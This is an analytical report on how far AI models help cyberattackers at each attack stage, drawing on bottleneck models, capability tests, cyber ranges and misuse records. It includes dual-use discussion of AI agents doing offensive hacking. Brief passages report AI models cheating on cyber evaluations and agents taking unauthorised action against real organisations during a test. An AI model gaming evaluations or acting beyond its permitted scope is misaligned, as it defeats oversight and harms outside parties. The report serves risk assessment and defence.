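A step may hold attackers back because it gets harder the more often they do it, such as finding another company that is still vulnerable. The institute calls this a rate-limiting step if the difficulty rises steeply. A member of its panel described how a cheap new exploit sets off a wave of ransomware that ends within a couple of weeks, once the gangs have "used up" the vulnerable victims. Reactions to the attacks, such as police attention or better defences, may also hold attackers back. Fear of retaliation matters too. One ransomware gang apologised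 after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital.

The institute concludes that an advance in AI will greatly increase the rate of a kind of attack only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, it does not help defenders equally, and there is no important counter-reaction.

Denial of service illustrates these conditions. Attackers who flood a large network with generic traffic need a supply of machines that are easy to take over and profitable victims without protection. AI changes neither very much, so the institute expects little growth in generic floods. A flood that imitates real customers, for instance by filling in the bakery's order form thousands of times, is harder to block, but the attacker has to tailor it to each site. AI can do the tailoring, so the institute expects more floods of this kind.

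For targeted phishing, it lists choosing targets, writing the messages, moving through the network, gaining higher access rights, and finding what is worth stealing as the current bottlenecks. Only the first two overlap much with the three from Rodriguez and colleagues, whose list stops once the message reaches the target. The shorter list is enough for assessing whether AI will lead to more stolen passwords, but the longer one is better for analyzing an attack that spreads through a company.

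The institute also criticises the DeepMind work for ignoring the balance between attackers and defenders, and for leaving out "softer" skills such as money laundering. The second criticism is fair, because the seven stages end with the attacker's actions inside the target, so a survey that uses them cannot find a bottleneck in collecting or hiding the money. However, the institute's own analysis rests on yes-or-no judgements without cost estimates, and its *AI and Cybersecurity* describes the whole project as an early, partial draft. Its forecasts of the AI needed for each step are also dated, because they start from GPT-4, a 2023 model.

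### Does every bottleneck have to improve?

The institute's first condition seems to contradict the cost calculation, in which help at any costly stage makes the attack somewhat cheaper. The difference is whether attackers can move effort between stages. *Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) models the case in which they cannot. Each stage has a fixed capacity, and the chain's output equals the smallest capacity.

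One of Phetmanee's examples has three stages with capacities of 3, 1 and 4. Suppose a gang has one person who can research three bakeries a day, another who can write one convincing message, and a third who can launder the proceeds of four thefts. The gang can carry out one attack a day, and faster research alone wouldn't change that. If AI makes the message writer ten times faster, the gang can carry out three attacks a day, and research becomes the limit. If AI also speeds up research without bound, the gang can carry out four, but no more as long as a human has to launder the money.

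Phetmanee proves that output rises only if every stage tied for slowest improves, and that it can never exceed the capacity of the slowest stage that AI cannot speed up. Both results follow almost directly from treating output as the smallest stage capacity, so their value depends on whether those capacities are fixed. A lone intruder who saves a week on the back door can spend it on research, so the cost shares describe that person better. A gang of specialists is closer to Phetmanee's model, until it hires or retrains people. A criminal market in which people buy services from one another probably falls somewhere in between.

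The same model gives a version of the institute's third condition, in which the ratio of attackers' output to defenders' output rises only if the attackers gain proportionally more than the defenders. But Phetmanee treats the two sides as independent, so the model leaves out the counter-reactions in the second condition.

AI may weaken those reactions too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak security, argues that AI could blur the traces investigators use to identify attackers, so that more of them escape punishment. The paper is also concerned that AI could replace the human labour of launching attacks. If thousands of stolen passwords appear online at once, a gang may have too few people to use them all, but it could hand the work to AI systems. An estimate of what a single attack costs can easily miss this bottleneck, because it appears only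 when there are more targets than people to attack them.

### When the bottleneck moves

Estimates of the resources attacks need without AI are still a useful baseline, but they don't describe attackers who have AI. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that writing exploits for already disclosed flaws had historically been the step most limited by scarce expertise, and that with the newest models this bottleneck had "largely fallen away". According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the work now takes hours instead of weeks. Anthropic notes that finding targets, getting the exploit to them and avoiding detection still take time and resources.

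Writing exploits is mainly part of weaponisation, the most expensive stage in the Google survey. Weaponisation also includes building the remote-access program and the file that carries it, so its cost may not have disappeared entirely. If it had, reconnaissance would now be the most expensive stage, with 30 per cent of the remaining cost, followed by actions on objectives with 27 per cent.

It therefore helps to estimate how much effort each stage takes attackers without AI and how much it takes with the AI they can already use. The first estimate is the baseline for measuring how much AI has changed so far, and the second shows where further help would matter most. An analyst who had only the first would keep testing new models on exploit writing long after it had stopped holding attackers back.

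## Testing what AI can do at each stage

Once the analyst knows which stages take attackers a lot of effort or money, the next step is to test whether AI can do the work at those stages. Testers mainly use isolated hacking challenges, studies comparing people with and without AI, and cyber ranges, and a good result means something different in each.

### What each kind of test can measure

An isolated hacking challenge, or capture-the-flag challenge, is a small system with a planted weakness and hidden text, called the flag. It might be a copy of the bakery's ordering website with a single flaw, and the AI passes if it uses the flaw to read the flag. Because a challenge tests only one or two skills, testers can usually match the result to a stage. But they can't tell whether the AI would have chosen the website as a target in a real attack, or what it would have done after breaking in.

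Human studies measure uplift directly, and testers can see at which point in an attack people with AI start to do better than people without it. But recruiting participants and running the study takes months, and by the time the results appear, attackers have newer AI.

In a cyber range, the AI has to get through a simulated network in many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. A range for the bakery might start on the flour buyer's computer and end on the machine that holds the recipe. Testers can see whether the AI links the steps together, but if it fails at step 10, they don't learn how well it would do at step 11.

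### Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025

For their own test, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 challenges covering the bottlenecks they had identified. The challenges came from a private library belonging to the company Pattern Labs, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. The model had 30 turns at each challenge and could enter one command per turn. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 of medium difficulty, and one of the 12 hard ones.

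The table shows the success rate for each skill next to the cost shares from Google's survey of experts. The match between skills and stages is approximate because some skills are used in several stages.

| Skill | Success rate | Main stages it serves | Share of an average attack's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | Installation; command and control | 3%; 6% |
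| Malware development | 30% | Weaponisation | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 11% | Reconnaissance | 19% |
| Exploitation, including writing exploits | 6% | Weaponisation; exploitation | 36%; 10% |

Gemini did best at the skill used in the two cheapest stages. In weaponisation, the most expensive stage, it could often write malware but hardly ever a working exploit, a difference that a single score for the stage would have hidden.

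Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the operational security challenges were easier because they needed fewer long sequences of exactly correct commands. Gemini often got command options wrong or invented them. On harder challenges it fell back on generic approaches or kept trying small variations of the same idea. These are general weaknesses of AI models, not specific to hacking, so they seemed likely to fade as models improved.

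The percentages rest on very few successes. A rate of 6.25 per cent could be one success in 16, and 11.11 per cent could be one in nine. If so, one more success would have doubled either rate. Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably concluded from the scores that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities", but that conclusion soon became outdated.

### How far newer models have overtaken those scores

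The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar set of challenges at four levels of difficulty. Tasks at the top level typically need a person with over ten years' experience, and no AI model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

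AISI also estimates how long each challenge would take a human expert, then works out the length of task at which an AI model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this came to 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the figure had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by May, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks every time, though each would take an expert eight to 12 hours, so the test no longer had tasks difficult enough to challenge it. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed real experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

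Testers have responded by building harder challenges that divide a stage into smaller parts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. In one test, the AI had to find flaws in open-source software without hints and then exploit them. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4 per cent of the targets and the stronger Mythos 5 on 80 per cent, but Mythos 5 built 13 complete exploits and Opus 5 built four. In another test, the models started from known crashes in Firefox. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, Opus 5 in 131, and the older Opus 4.8 in 22.

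An analyst who tested only flaw-finding would have rated Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as equals, so it makes sense to treat finding flaws and exploiting them as separate stages. The exploit figures probably overstate what the AI could do to an ordinary user's browser, because the test left out some of Firefox's protective layers. Even so, the best models could reliably exploit flaws in the laboratory by mid-2026, whereas exploitation had been Gemini's weakest skill in 2025. Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1, which matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its cyber tests.

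Some stages have been tested less. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) listed no tests for keeping access and evading detection, which Rodriguez and colleagues also considered neglected, and no dedicated test for writing exploits. Several exploit tests now exist. Evading detection, which was Gemini's best skill, remains much harder to test because the test must include a person or system trying to detect the attack.

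### People with and without AI

The largest study to follow people through whole attack chains found less uplift than these scores might suggest. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants had AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest did not. They worked on three attack chains, which involved attacking networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

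In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people finished a chain. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among participants with a technical background. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The trial split 157 people by skill and by access to AI, so the groups were small and it could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

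The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", in which AI gave beginners enough basic skill or motivation to carry on. This is capability uplift at the start of an attack, and it would matter most where the early stages keep people out. The AI models' safeguards refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40 per cent of those refused had to ask three or more further times.

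RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, which can run commands themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and all the challenges together cost less than $20. The person running the agents gave instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process hung.

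Participants in the trial used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its advice, carry it out and report back what happened. An agent removes most of that work. The trial therefore measured the uplift from one way of using AI in 2025, not the limit of what AI can give a novice. The retest also has a flaw. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that another model had left on the target. Some of the times and costs may therefore be too low, though a real attacker could benefit in the same way from an earlier break-in.

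The NeuroGrid hacking contest offers a larger sample but weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight with 958 human teams, on 36 challenges over 72 hours. About 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of the human teams, and AI's advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams. The contest did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the people who entered with it may have been more skilled or committed to begin with. The organisers also sorted the challenges by technical field, so the results are hard to apply to particular attack stages.

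### The corporate range and the industrial range

AISI has published the most detailed series of results on long attacks. Its main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The AI starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI built both ranges with weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software and reused passwords.

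These attacks begin after the attacker has got in, though AISI often describes them as end-to-end. Most of the 32 steps therefore belong to the last of Lockheed Martin's seven stages, or to Malone's second chain, the one inside the network. The ranges don't show whether an AI could have got the flour buyer to open the price list.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed an average of only 1.7 steps on the corporate range, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven, and none got past the third.

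The best single run on the corporate range reached step 22. That is 69 per cent of the steps but only about six of the 14 hours that AISI thought a human expert would need. The remaining ten steps would take the expert about eight hours, or 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes each for the first 22. Counting steps therefore made the AI look closer to finishing than it was. (AISI has since given the human time as about 20 hours, which shows how rough these estimates are.)

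Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and AISI found no point at which the gains stopped. Multiplying the budget by a given factor added roughly the same amount of progress each time. The operator needed no extra technical skill to get this benefit, so an attacker can to some extent buy abilities they lack. Because results depend on the budget, a range result is only meaningful alongside it. The results below are for 100 million tokens per attempt.

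| Published in 2026 | Model | Complete runs, corporate range | Complete runs, industrial range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 | None |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the corporate range, averaging 22 steps over ten attempts versus 16 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished it within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported GPT-5.5's first result as two complete runs in ten, and AISI later put the figure at three. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview scored twice as high as the earlier one in AISI's tests, so an analyst who waits for the next named release may miss a large change.

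With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the gap between three and six successes could partly be luck. The rise from no complete runs in February to eight in ten in July is too large to be explained by luck.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, planned to let anybody download the model, and a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own machines. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate exploit-writing test with 41 flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Still, Kimi K3 completed one run in ten, so such an attack no longer requires a model whose developer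 can cut the attacker off.

### Where the models got stuck

A failed run on a range can be misleading about which stage of an attack is the bottleneck. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed on the industrial range, AISI cautioned that this did not show it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computer network that comes before them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 had the same trouble. The tests therefore mostly measured the beginning of the attack, although they were meant to measure the last part.

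Opus 5 also failed to finish the industrial range, although it did better than Mythos Preview on the corporate one. A model's rank on one network evidently doesn't determine its rank on another.

On the corporate range, GLM-5.2, another downloadable Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives two possible explanations: the model may have lacked the skill for the next step, or may have been unable to sustain a long plan. These lead to different conclusions about the stage. A tester could distinguish them by starting the model afresh at step 12. If it succeeds, the length of the attack was probably the problem.

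AISI has also built a harder version of the corporate range, called "Doing Life". Every machine has antivirus software, old and insecure network protocols are turned off, and the machines sign their traffic so that an intruder can't alter it in transit. As of July 2026, no model had finished it. Opus 5 came closest, reaching step 22 of 23, and Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both reached step 21.

In the strict sense of the 2011 kill chain model, those defences broke the chain. But an intruder who completes 22 of 23 steps has taken over much of the network, and could steal plenty on the way even without reaching the final goal. Another defence at step 22 would be worth less than the same defence at step five.

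Other testers have found AI agents less dependable. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab tested breaking in through websites separately from moving through the network afterwards. The agents exploited real flaws and made progress through company-like networks, but they missed less obvious ways in and struggled with long chains of steps after entry. Their results also varied widely between runs, which is tolerable for an attacker with many targets but probably not for one who needs a particular target.

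### Does skill at every stage add up to an attack?

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (June 2025), Dubber and Lazar gave examples of AI helping at each of Lockheed Martin's seven stages. They concluded that automating the whole attack was technically feasible, since AI already supported every stage. They considered AI's support weakest at the last stage, which needs an AI that makes decisions in a messy environment, and thought the main remaining obstacle was joining the parts together.

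At the time, examples of AI helping at each stage were weak evidence that AI could carry out a whole attack. The examples came from different systems, including a 2022 research prototype for command and control and Gemini, which state hackers had asked for advice. Helping with a stage is also a much lower standard than completing it reliably. An AI that succeeds nine times in ten at each of seven stages gets through all of them less than half the time, unless it can retry. Gemini 2.0 Flash, tested in the same year, had a success rate far below nine in ten.

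Later tests confirmed that joining the steps of an attack is a separate skill from performing them. To measure it, the security company Irregular built a set of attack scenarios in which the AI must choose between branches, respect constraints and recover from its own mistakes. *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail to put them in sequence. In Anthropic's tests on a selection of nine scenarios, Mythos 5 solved 47 per cent, although it had written working Firefox exploits in 88 per cent of its attempts. Opus 5 solved 33.7 per cent of the same selection.

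Dubber and Lazar's conclusion has held up better than their argument for it. They expected somebody to build an attack system from specialised modules, with one for research, another for writing malware and another to direct the rest. Instead, general-purpose models learned to link the steps. Opus 5 finished the corporate range eight times in ten, although Anthropic did not deliberately train it on hacking tasks. Those runs were largely in the stage that Dubber and Lazar had thought weakest.

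The results don't prove them right about the whole chain, because AISI's ranges leave out getting into the network and their corporate network is small. The results do support the claim that AI can carry out the part of an attack inside a poorly defended network on its own.

### The cost compared with a human expert

The ranges come with a human time, which allows a rough cost comparison. At the salary in Google's survey, an expert costs about $250 an hour, so 20 hours on the corporate range would cost about $5,000. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable Chinese model.

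None of those three models has finished the range, however, so cost per success is a fairer comparison with the expert than cost per attempt. A model that finishes three times in ten needs a little over three attempts per success on average, so it costs less than the expert if each attempt costs less than $1,500. That is nearly 18 times the price of a run with Opus 4.6, so a stronger model with that success rate could cost much more per run and still be cheaper than the expert.

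This calculation assumes that failed attempts cost only money, which is true in a laboratory. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and spoil the next one, and an expert who works quietly would then be worth the higher price. The range also leaves out the attacker's work of choosing a target, getting in and monitoring the AI.

In other ways the comparison understates what AI offers. It leaves out throughput uplift, since an attacker can run many copies of an AI at once, while an expert can attack only one network at a time. An hourly rate, like the working days in Google's survey, also does not capture capability uplift for a novice who would never have finished the range without AI.

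### What the tests leave out

Most published ranges have no defenders. "The Last Ones" has no security staff to remove the AI, no detection tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a path to the goal, which a real network may not have. AISI therefore limits its claim to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already reach.

Tests that don't penalise detection may overstate what AI attackers can do, because these attackers seem to be conspicuous. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that current models' attack activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* could alter their malicious code to get past some defences on individual machines, but they still left warning signals. On AISI's corporate range, an AI that set off an alarm at step three would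 still get full marks for completing the other 29 steps. That score wouldn't show that it could get that far in a bank with security analysts on duty overnight.

AISI's narrow challenges use a simple agent set-up and a tight token limit to keep results comparable over time, so their scores understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model. But testers usually switch off the developer's safeguards to find out the most a model can do. Their scores therefore measure the model without safeguards, and members of the public who use it through the developer's own service would meet more refusals.

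A model can also score well by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the AI reaches the flag by a route the testers didn't intend, the run may be poor evidence of its ability at the stage being tested. But real attackers often take unintended routes, so testers have to read what the AI did before deciding whether a success counts.

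Making the tests more realistic creates risks. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. Testers who connect a range to the outside world for realism have to stop the AI from leaving it.

Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests would be much more complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders too, which tests of attack alone cannot measure. AISI plans ranges with live monitoring and incident response, which should make it possible to record both the step at which defenders first notice the AI and the step at which it stops.

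## Reading the record of real attacks stage by stage

Laboratory tests can show what AI can do at a stage, but not how often attackers use it there or how much faster they get through an actively defended network. Analysts need records of real attacks to learn that. AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do, which is mostly preparation, while security companies can see what attackers do to their victims from the break-in onwards. An analyst who uses only one of these sources will misjudge the part of the chain it leaves out.

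### What attackers ask AI to do

In June 2026 Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its AI model, Claude, for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts in that period, but these had enough detail to classify. The researchers summarised what each account had done, picked out the attack techniques in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

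| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Three of the rows (disguising code, tampering with security tools and hiding inside a legitimate program) are techniques for evading defences, so they overlap with the first row. MITRE has since split the defence evasion tactic in two, so anyone who repeats the study with the current version of ATT&CK will get two figures instead of the 84.4 per cent.

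Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI more in the early stages of an attack than in the later stages. Lateral movement made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations, or about 100. Gaining higher access rights, copying data out of the network and disrupting the target's systems each made up 2.4 to 2.8 per cent.

The 6.5 per cent for lateral movement, however, is a share of all the accounts, and many of these people may never have broken into a network, so they had no occasion to move through one. A better measure would count only the attackers who got in. Others may have asked Claude for a program and then run it themselves, or used another company's model for the later work, and Anthropic would not see that activity.

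The ATT&CK labels also describe what a piece of code does, which may differ from what the attacker was doing at the time. Collecting data from a machine belongs late in an attack, yet more than half of the accounts asked for help with it. Some of them were probably still writing a program that would collect data if it reached a victim's computer, and those requests belong to weaponisation.

### A risk score that adds

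A simple count gives a request for a phishing email the same weight as a request for help in taking over a company's network. To rank the accounts, Guru and colleagues gave each one an AI Risk Enablement Score between 0 and 100. As Guru and colleagues explain, it is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clearly the person means harm, how skilled they are, what other intelligence suggests about them, and how they try to avoid detection. Claude itself grades their skill from their prompts and use of tools.
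- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model can enable the harm requested and how risky the interface is. Interfaces that let the attacker automate actions score highest.
- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement, as Anthropic's automated classifiers and its investigators judge them.

Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed because, as in the kill chain, a missing piece stops the attacker. But Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, and for that purpose a zero may only mean that nobody has found the evidence yet.

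Suppose somebody uses Claude to write working malware for an attack on the bakery, and Anthropic finds no sign that they have sent it. The account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 60, well above the average of 46.8. Multiplying the three scores would give zero, the same as for a customer who asks for a bread recipe. Guru and colleagues also mention an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous exploit while experimenting. This user has no malicious intent, but the model has still provided a good deal of uplift.

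They acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also hides differences between accounts. An account with 20 points in each part also scores 60, although its owner may already have done some damage and the person who wrote the unsent malware has done none. For decisions about particular stages, the separate parts are more useful than the total.

The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, nearly ten above the mean, and no other technique was as strongly associated with a high score. This finding may be partly circular, because Guru and colleagues mention lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring, which could itself raise the scores of these accounts. They did check for this problem with technical skill. When they removed skill from the score, it correlated only weakly with the remaining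 score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and the ranking of accounts hardly changed. A similar check for lateral movement would make the result more convincing.

The number of techniques an account used was no better a guide to its risk, with a correlation of 0.27. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled people in the sample used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The account behind GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, had the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. This is another reason not to measure danger by counting ATT&CK techniques.

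### Did attackers move deeper into networks?

Between the first and second half of the year, the share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent. Requests for help with finding valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 per cent, and requests for help with automated copying of data out of it rose by 6.2 per cent. Requests for help with developing capabilities fell by 12 per cent, and those for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. Anthropic describes the change in requests as a shift from getting into systems to working inside them.

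The direction is plausible, but the evidence for a large shift is thin. The changes in individual techniques are small, and Guru and colleagues report that use stayed heavy in the early stages of attacks and light in the late stages throughout the year. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The share of accounts above the risk threshold rose more sharply, but that can happen when many accounts sit just below the threshold, even if the typical score rises only a little.

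Some of the apparent growth could also come from better detection. If Anthropic became better at spotting dangerous accounts during the year, more of them would appear in the second half even if attackers had not changed. Guru and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but reply that more people, including those of low and medium skill, were asking for help with work inside networks. Better detection could produce that pattern too, if it improved most for the activities Anthropic considers most dangerous. Running the same detection methods over both halves of the year would help separate the two explanations.

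Later cases point the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out attacks directly or orchestrated them, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But Anthropic chose these as its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical misuse, so they don't indicate how many attackers use AI this way.

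### How attackers get in

The records of victims start roughly where those of AI companies become thin. In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) compares the year from July 2025 to June 2026 with the year before. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, gives the changes in how intruders first got in:

| Way in | Share of incidents, 2025 | Share of incidents, 2026 |
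|---|---|---|
| Exploiting public-facing applications | 15% | 24% |
| Phishing | 7% | 23% |
| Social engineering | 15% | 7% |

Social engineering means tricking people, and phishing is one form of it. Microsoft must count them separately here, because social engineering accounts for 7 per cent and phishing for 23. Together they rose from 22 to 30 per cent, an increase of about a third, while phishing alone more than tripled. Some of the apparent rise in phishing may therefore come from analysts labelling similar cases differently. Microsoft thinks AI-written messages probably explain part of the rise in phishing, and that AI tools for finding flaws are probably linked to the rise in exploitation.

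Other records also show that exploitation has grown. In the 2026 edition of the yearly breach report from Verizon, the American telecoms company, exploited flaws became the most common way in. They accounted for 31 per cent of breaches, against 13 per cent for stolen or misused credentials (Underhill, 2026, *2026 Verizon DBIR*). Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), which draws on incidents from the insurer Beazley's security business, reports a similar rise in ransomware cases. Among those in which investigators could work out how the attacker got in, the share that began with an exploited external service doubled from 14 to 28 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

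It is much less clear that AI caused the growth. PT Security's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) notes that Verizon's data cover November 2024 to October 2025, so they end before the 2026 models that could reliably turn flaws into working exploits in laboratory tests. There are also simpler explanations, since attackers do not need AI to exploit flaws that have gone unfixed for months. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on an American government list of those known to be under attack. They also faced 50 per cent more critical flaws, according to theCUBE Research's *Verizon’s 2026 DBIR and the Gap Between Risk and Response* (2026).

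Phishing attacks with and without AI have at least been compared. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reports click rates as high as 54 per cent when attackers build AI into their phishing operations, against roughly 12 per cent for more traditional campaigns. The real difference is probably smaller, because 54 per cent seems to be a high point and 12 per cent a typical value. Gangs that adopt AI early may also have already been better at phishing.

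The value of the extra clicks depends on the target. If the intruder can write to only one person at the bakery, the flour buyer, better emails raise the chance of a click from 12 to 54 per cent. If the intruder can write to 20 people at a company and needs only one of them to click, the old success rate was already about 92 per cent, assuming each person decides independently. The better emails AI produces can then add at most about 8 percentage points.

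### How fast they move once inside

Microsoft's most striking claim is about what attackers do after the break-in. According to Coker, AI has let them cut the time for finding credentials, moving laterally and copying data out from days to minutes. Microsoft uses the same phrase about the "security cycle" in general in the opening statement of its report, so the phrase may be more a summary of several trends than a measurement of any one.

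According to a more cautious Microsoft (2026) digest of the report for security managers, AI still orchestrates few intrusions, and people still direct most complex ones to a meaningful degree. One ransomware group took as little as 24 hours from exploiting a website to deploying its ransomware, but that speed alone does not show that the group used AI. "Days to minutes" therefore seems to describe individual steps in the quickest attacks.

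Actual times are available for a set of data thefts that Anthropic calls GTG-50014. Anthropic suspects that the thieves are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. In one breach, they were stealing data in bulk from an enterprise software company within hours of first access. In another, they used a single stolen developer token, a credential that software uses in place of a password, to gain full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third operation, they collected login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

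Malone estimated in 2016 that a sophisticated attacker needed one to three days to gain high-level access rights. The three hours in Anthropic's case is eight to 24 times faster, if he meant calendar days. The comparison is rough, because a developer's token may carry wide powers from the start, and Malone had in mind attacks on specialised systems inside company networks. His figure is also an estimate for an ordinary attack, while Anthropic's comes from a case that it thought worth publishing. A better baseline would be how long the same thieves took before they had AI, but nobody has reported that.

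The tokens for all 40 companies came from a single store of login sessions, after the thieves had breached a software provider that served those companies. The agents therefore did not spend the 34 hours, less than an hour per company, breaking into one company after another. Much of the speed came from the way online services connect their customers. AI may have shortened the work, but a thief who reached that store without AI would also have found the 40 companies' tokens in it.

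AI would plausibly save time here because it can explore an unfamiliar network for the intruder. Malone allowed one to two weeks or more for this work, since an intruder has to learn how the organisation has arranged its systems. Anthropic reports that the thieves often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to examine the network, write and run programs, and report back. If the bakery kept its recipes among thousands of badly named files in online storage, the intruder would no longer have to read through them.

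GTG-50014 also fits the seven stages poorly. Most of the intrusions began with credentials that already worked, so the thieves often had little need to prepare or install malware. Anthropic drew its own chain for the group: finding exposed credentials, testing them, expanding access, copying data, storing it and making money from it. The 2011 scheme ends inside the victim's network, so it doesn't cover the last steps.

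### What victims do not see

One of the thieves in GTG-50014 used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys and passwords that developers had left in them. A second system collected credentials from GitHub, the code-sharing site. Together, the two systems supplied the initial access for most of that person's confirmed breaches. None of this work touched the victims' networks, so an investigator called in afterwards would find a login with a valid credential and treat it as the start of the attack. Automation may have changed the preparation more than any later stage.

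Microsoft can sometimes observe more of an attack, partly because it owns GitHub. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an AI-driven hacking framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to identify themselves. AI agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the organisations that had installed them. This is one of the few published cases in which a defender observed AI in both the early and late stages of an attack.

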